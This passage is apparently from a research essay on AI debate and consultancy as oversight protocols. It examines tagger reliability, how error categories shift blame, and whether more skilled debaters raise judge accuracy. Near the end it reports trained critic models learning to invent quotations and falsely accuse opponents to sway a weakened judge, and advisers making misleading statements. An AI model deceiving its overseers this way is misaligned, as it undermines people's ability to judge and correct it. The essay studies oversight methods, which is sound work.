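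### Relying on contrasts between formats

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates are uncertain, and rely on the contrasts between conditions instead. If the tagger has the same bias everywhere, they argue, a large difference should survive it. The formula for the observed rate supports them. With constant sensitivity and specificity,

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

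The factor in brackets is between 0 and 1 for any tagger that does better than chance. Its errors therefore shrink a real difference but can't create one. A tagger at 0.9 for both measures would turn a real fall of 64 percentage points into the 51 that Claude Opus reported for gpt-oss-20B between consultancy and debate. (If a tagger and a person apply a tag equally often, the factor is also equal to Cohen's kappa between them, with the person's labels taken as correct. A kappa of 0.62 then means that the tagger reports about 62% of a real difference.)

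All of this fails if the tagger's accuracy differs between formats. Suppose judges verify in half of the transcripts in each format. In consultancies, the tagger's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so it reports 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 50%. In debates, its sensitivity is 0.6 and its specificity is 0.95, so it reports 0.6 × 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 32.5%. Anyone comparing the two percentages would wrongly conclude that a critic makes judges verify less, because the difference comes entirely from the tagger's accuracy.

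Such a change could happen for at least two reasons. In a consultancy, a judge that traces a program has to describe the trace. In a debate, the critic may already have described it, so a judge that redoes the trace and confirms the result in a sentence can look as if it is only restating what the critic said. The tagger might also miss more real checks in a longer transcript.

The GPT-5.5 labels suggest that the tagger's error rates vary in practice. Model advisers made misleading statements in 68% of conversations when defending a false answer and 5% when defending a true one, a difference of 63 points. If the error rates were constant, the difference couldn't exceed the factor in brackets, which is about 0.5, or 50 points, for this tag based on the agreement figures. This estimate is rough, but the likely explanation is that advisers defending a true answer say little that anyone would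 call misleading, and the disputed cases are mostly in conversations about false answers.

The tagger's accuracy would have to differ greatly between formats to explain the result for gpt-oss-20B. If the judge really verified in 82% of correct verdicts in both formats, and the tagger made no false alarms, its sensitivity in debates would have to be 0.38, so it would miss more than 60% of the real checks there and none in consultancies. In the opening-only formats, verification fell by the same amount, from 67% to 16%. In wrong verdicts, which the table leaves out, it fell from 35% in consultancies to none in debates.

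Qwen3.5-35B judged the same programming questions, and its verification rate, measured with the same tagger, hardly changed when a critic was present. If the debate format always made the tagger miss checks, this rate should have fallen too. The tagger may still recognise long, explicit checks in any format but miss brief ones when a critic has spoken. However, a real fall in verification is by far the most likely explanation for gpt-oss-20B's lower rate.

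The evidence that judges verified less once a critic spoke is weaker for Qwen3-4B. Its rate fell from 67% in full consultancies to 53% in full debates, but a tagger that missed a fifth of the real checks in debates could explain this. Chance might also explain it, because each percentage for the programming judges is based on only 51 to 89 transcripts. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for a 14-point fall includes zero even with 89 transcripts in each. The opening-only formats give better evidence, with a fall from 61% to 25%. The claim is therefore well supported for one of the two pairings, and for the one with Qwen3-4B mainly when the judge saw only the opening statements.

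A person could test the stronger result by reading 20 of gpt-oss-20B's correct debate verdicts, chosen at random. They should find real verification in about 6 if the tagger is right, and in about 16 if the tagger caused the entire fall.

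## How the choice of categories changes which tactic seems to dominate

Even a perfect tagger could count only the categories on its list. Whoever writes the list also decides which participant to blame for each category and how finely to divide the blame. Regrouping the figures published by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues can change what looks like the main cause.

### Who gets the blame for missing evidence

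Michael and colleagues list "cannot extract key evidence" as a judge error in their error table, and apply it to 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In their abstract, they attribute the same 52% to debaters "obfuscating the relevant evidence from the judge". Both descriptions fit the 13 transcripts, but they lead to different predictions. If the judge questioned the consultant badly, training should help. Participants suggested, for example, asking the consultant to extend a quotation already given or to quote from a part of the story not yet covered, and careful questioning did bring out the right evidence in some consultancies. But if the consultant hid the evidence well, the problem should get worse as consultants become more skilled, as Michael and colleagues predict in their abstract.

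The published percentages imply 42 tags on 25 wrong consultancies. The table below shows how the totals change after attributing the evidence tag to the dishonest consultant instead of the judge, and then after doing the same with "misled by intuition". The second change is reasonable because Michael and colleagues define that tag as the dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition.

| Tags on wrong consultancies | Judge | Dishonest consultant | Honest consultant | Question |
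|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Evidence tag moved | 19 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Intuition tag moved as well | 13 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

The judge's share falls from 76% to 31% without anyone changing a tag on a transcript.

A missing passage also counts as a different person's error in each protocol. Under the published scheme, the missing invoice line in the Pashkov consultancy would count as the judge's failure to extract it. If the honest debater had left out the same line in the debate, it would have counted as the debater's error. Michael and colleagues don't apply the extraction tag to debates, although a debate judge can also ask for evidence. There is a good reason for this, since a debate has someone whose job is to supply the missing line. But it means that differences in judge errors between the two protocols partly reflect different rules for assigning blame.

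Neither list can be used to rank dishonest tactics, because hardly any of its categories describe one. For debates, "misled by intuition" is the only category that Michael and colleagues define by something the dishonest debater does. It applies to 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, but it would come first in a ranking of tactics only because no other tactic is listed. Khan and colleagues have a tag with the same name, but they define it as the judge relying on incorrect intuition or prior beliefs, and it applies to only 5% of the debates their judges got wrong. Because the definitions differ, these percentages don't show that dishonest debaters exploited intuition about six times as often in one study as in the other.

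In 11 of the 24 wrong debates in the New York University study, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. The published headline is that the honest debater made a mistake in 46% of wrong debates. But the dishonest debater had read the same story and, in most of these debates, presumably left that evidence out too. A codebook of tactics with a "withheld evidence" tag could therefore produce the headline that withholding evidence was the dominant dishonest tactic, at about 46%. Both headlines could be true of the same 11 transcripts, as they are in the lighthouse debate, where neither side mentions the barrel.

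### Splitting and merging categories

The counts below are derived from published percentages. The percentages in the first study, by Michael and colleagues, fit 24 wrong debates between human debaters. Those in the second, by Khan and colleagues, fit 57 wrong debates between language models of the GPT-4 generation.

| Who or what the tag blames | Human debaters, 24 wrong debates | Model debaters, 57 wrong debates |
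|---|---|---|
| Judge | Inattentive 9, misled by intuition 7, ended too early 6, misread the question 4, relied on superficial behaviour 3, last-minute swing 2, swayed by rhetoric 2 | Inattentive 14, misled by intuition 3, chose the wrong answer by accident 2, invalid logic 1 |
| *Judge total* | *33* | *20* |
| Honest debater | Poor use of evidence 11, lack of clash 5, said something false 2, confusing debate 1 | Poor use of evidence 38, lack of clash 15, confusing debate 5, ignored the judge's concern 3 |
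| *Honest debater total* | *19* | *61* |
| Question | Bad question 3, turns on fine differences in meaning 2, answer only implicit 1 | Hard to show with quotes 15, answer only implicit 8 |
| *Question total* | *6* | *23* |
| **All tags** | **58** | **104** |

In the first study, the most common single tag is the honest debater's poor use of evidence. But judge errors are more common as a group, making up 57% of the tags (33 of 58), against 33% for honest debater errors. A researcher could therefore report either the honest debater or the judge as the main source of mistakes, depending on whether they compare single tags or groups of tags. In the second study, honest debater errors include the most common tag and are also the largest group, with 59% of the tags against 19% for judge errors.

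The judge's lead in the first study comes partly from the list of categories, which divides the judge's failings in debates into seven kinds and the honest debater's into four. A judge who skims the speeches, misreads the question and stops after one round can get three tags, while a debater who misses the best passage, chooses a poor substitute and then quotes it again may get only one.

Some of the judge categories also depend on the rules of the experiment. "Ended too early" and "last-minute swing" (stopping immediately after switching answers) require a judge who decides when to stop, so they can't occur in the fixed-length debates of Khan and colleagues. Removing those two categories from the first study lowers the judge's share of tags from 57% to 50% (25 of the remaining 50).

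A stricter comparison keeps only the categories about people that have the same name in both lists. These are inattention and intuition for the judge, and evidence use, lack of clash and confusing debate for the honest debater. In the first study this leaves 16 judge tags and 17 debater tags, so the judge's lead disappears. In the second it leaves 17 judge tags and 58 debater tags. The studies still differ widely, which suggests that the difference between the lists isn't the only cause. The debaters are a likely explanation, because the models often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of presenting new evidence.

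However, deleting categories can give different results from tagging the debates again with a shorter list. An annotator who couldn't use "misread the question" might have chosen "inattentive" for some of those debates. Categories that share a name also differ in what they include. For example, Khan and colleagues count misreading the debate as inattention, but Michael and colleagues don't.

Small changes to the list of categories can also reorder the individual tags in the first study. In their introduction, Michael and colleagues merge the two kinds of early stopping into one category, which covers 33% of wrong debates. It ranks third, ahead of "misled by intuition" at 29%, while "ended too early" alone ranks fourth at 25%. Merging inattention with misreading the question would give a category covering 9 to 13 debates, depending on how many have both tags. The upper figure is more than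 the 11 debates tagged for poor use of evidence.

Splitting a category can have the same effect. Khan and colleagues describe several ways their honest debaters used evidence badly, such as missing a passage that clearly supported the correct answer or one that disproved an opponent's claim. If Michael and colleagues had split their 11 cases into those two categories, with 6 in one and 5 in the other, inattention would have come first with 9.

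The top tag in the second study is much harder to displace. If its 38 cases were split into two categories, the larger would still have at least 19, more than any other tag. Another tag could tie or overtake it only if the cases were split into three or more. Merging all four judge categories wouldn't displace it either, because together they have only 20 tags. The finding that model debaters of that period chose their evidence badly therefore holds under most reasonable changes to the list.

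### How many debates a group of tags covers

Shares of tags are hard to interpret because one debate can have several tags. A researcher usually wants to know the share of wrong debates in which the judge made *any* error. That share depends on how the tags overlap, which the published tables don't show, although the tag counts limit the range of possible values.

Suppose there are n wrong debates and a group contains k tags, which apply to c₁, c₂, …, cₖ of them. Let U be the number of debates with at least one tag from the group. Then

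max(c₁, …, cₖ) ≤ U ≤ min(n, c₁ + … + cₖ)

U, the number of debates with at least one tag from the group, is at least as large as the highest count for any single tag. The two are equal if every debate with another tag from the group also has the most common one. If no debate has two tags from the group, U is the sum of the counts. U can never exceed the total number of debates.

In the first study, the largest count for any judge error is 9 and the counts add up to 33, so judge errors appear in at least 9 and possibly all 24 of the wrong debates.

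| Share of wrong debates with at least one tag | Human debaters | Model debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 38% to 100% | 25% to 35% |
| Honest debater error | 46% to 79% | 67% to 100% |

In the first study, the ranges overlap so much that either group of errors could be more widespread. The judge might have erred in only 9 of the 24 debates, with several tags on each, while the honest debater erred in 19. Or the judge might have erred in all 24 and the honest debater in 11. Both cases would produce the same published percentages. In the second study, honest debater errors are more widespread however the tags overlap, because their minimum of 67% is above the judge's maximum of 35%.

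In the first study, the 33% figure for early stopping is the sum of 25% and 8%, so no debate had both of those tags. That puts at least 8 debates in the judge group, but inattention alone already puts 9 there, so the lower limit stays the same.

In their abstract, Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of wrong debates to mistakes by the honest debater, but that figure counts only the debates tagged for poor use of evidence. The honest debater group has eight other tags. The bounds for the whole group run from 46%, if the other tags appear only in the same 11 debates, to 79%, so the abstract may understate the group's share.

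Moving a category from one group to another can change the totals far more than overlap between categories does. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, so judge errors cover at least that share. If that failure is attributed to the dishonest consultant instead, the remaining judge errors cover between 14% and 35%, depending on how much they overlap.

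The same arithmetic gives a minimum for wrong debates in which the honest debater made an error and the judge did not. In the second study, at least 38 debates have an honest debater error and at most 20 have a judge error, so the minimum is 18 of the 57, or 32%. For the first study, the minimum is zero, because the judge may also have made a mistake in every debate in which the honest debater used evidence badly.

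### From honest mistakes to more skilled debaters

Michael and colleagues use their error shares to predict that as systems become more capable, debate should become more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In debates, 46% of mistakes involve an honest debater who could have done better, and they argue that greater skill should remove these mistakes. In consultancies, 52% of mistakes involve hidden evidence, a problem they argue greater skill should make worse.

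Their accuracy figures follow that pattern. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% versus 78%), but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 as the consultant (74% versus 80%). However, neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human one, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. GPT-4 was particularly bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may be partly responsible.

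The argument from error shares covers the honest side's skill in debates and the dishonest side's skill in consultancies, but in a debate both sides would improve. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say the effect of debater skill on outcomes needs further testing.

A simple formula shows what the error shares leave out. Let a be the current accuracy. Suppose that better debaters turn a share r of the wrong verdicts into right ones, and a share b of the right verdicts into wrong ones. Then

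change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ab

With 130 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones, accuracy (a) is 84%. If better use of evidence corrected all 11 tagged debates and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to about 92%. That gain would disappear if better dishonest debaters also won just 11 (8.5%) of the 130 debates they had lost. Because right verdicts are so much more common, each percentage point of right verdicts lost (b) cancels more than five percentage points of wrong verdicts corrected (r).

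The error table gives no information about b and only limited information about r, because a tag doesn't establish that fixing the mistake would have changed the verdict. In the study by Khan and colleagues, some correct answers were hard to show with quotations or were only implicit in the story, so even a more skilled debater might have had no better passage to quote. The tags for these two problems occur 23 times. If they all fell on debates with poor use of evidence, only 15 of those 38 debates would have had a plain answer and the evidence to quote for it.

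For b, the relevant debates are those the dishonest debater lost. To identify a winning argument that the dishonest debater missed, an annotator would have to invent it, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have found the reply. It is easier to identify a useful passage that the honest debater missed, because the annotator can find it in the story. Michael and colleagues also say that their high accuracy may be partly due to mistakes by dishonest debaters, and that reading transcripts is a poor way to find out.

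Generating several versions of a speech reveals some missed opportunities that no annotator could see in the final transcript. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model, prompted to rate persuasiveness, chose the best. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated versions was much larger for the dishonest debater than for the honest one, so a typical single attempt at defending a wrong answer fell well short of what the same model could produce. This method can't detect stronger arguments that the model didn't write in any version.

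### Testing the effect of skill directly

The alternative to reasoning from error shares is to vary the debaters' skill and measure accuracy. Khan and colleagues did this with 20 debaters, made from four language models with different methods of choosing or revising arguments. From the results of a tournament, they calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, with separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. If a debater's rating is C when it has the correct answer and I when it has the incorrect one, the predicted chance that the correct side wins against a copy of the same debater is

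P = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

Equal ratings give 50% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage for the correct side gives 76%. If greater skill raises both ratings by 100 points, accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy improves only if the correct side's rating rises faster than the incorrect side's.

The results of this tournament supported the prediction. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and judges were more accurate when copies of these debaters argued over a separate set of questions. For consultants, persuasiveness had the opposite effect. The debate results are much better evidence for the prediction than the error shares, because both sides improved together and the results include any gains by the dishonest side.

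The consultancy half of that comparison had a weakness, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers on a follow-up study. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. They also trained a model to win debates against itself, and measured its skill by how often it beat versions from other stages of training. Debate was the only protocol in which a stronger debater significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

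Results with human judges show a similar but less consistent trend. Khan and colleagues found that people judged less accurately when weaker models debated. But the two weaker models led to very similar accuracy, even though their Elo ratings from AI judges were 139 points apart. The better of the two was only 62 points below the strongest debater, which led to clearly higher accuracy. People and AI judges evidently find different arguments persuasive, so a debater's skill depends partly on who is judging.

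All of these studies hid a story from the judge. A separate experiment with seven language models found no such benefit from persuasiveness when the judge had all the information but was worse at reasoning. A debater can be more capable than the judge and still be unable to help. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater model solved more problems alone than the judge model did, but adding a critic helped in only three.

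Training gives debaters a much stronger incentive to find the strategies that Michael and colleagues worried about missing. In Kenton and colleagues' debate-training experiments on mathematics problems, the standard judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model trained without a critic. With a critic limited to short speeches, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

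The critic also conceded less as training went on. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the other side had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. An annotator who tagged only debates from early in training would have seen little sign of this. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

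Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to be more useful when it had an incentive to be truthful. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying solutions and another for getting the judge to the correct verdict. The first learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict. The assumption that skill will correct an honest debater's mistakes therefore depends on the judge responding to better arguments, and it can fail even when the debater knows the right answer.
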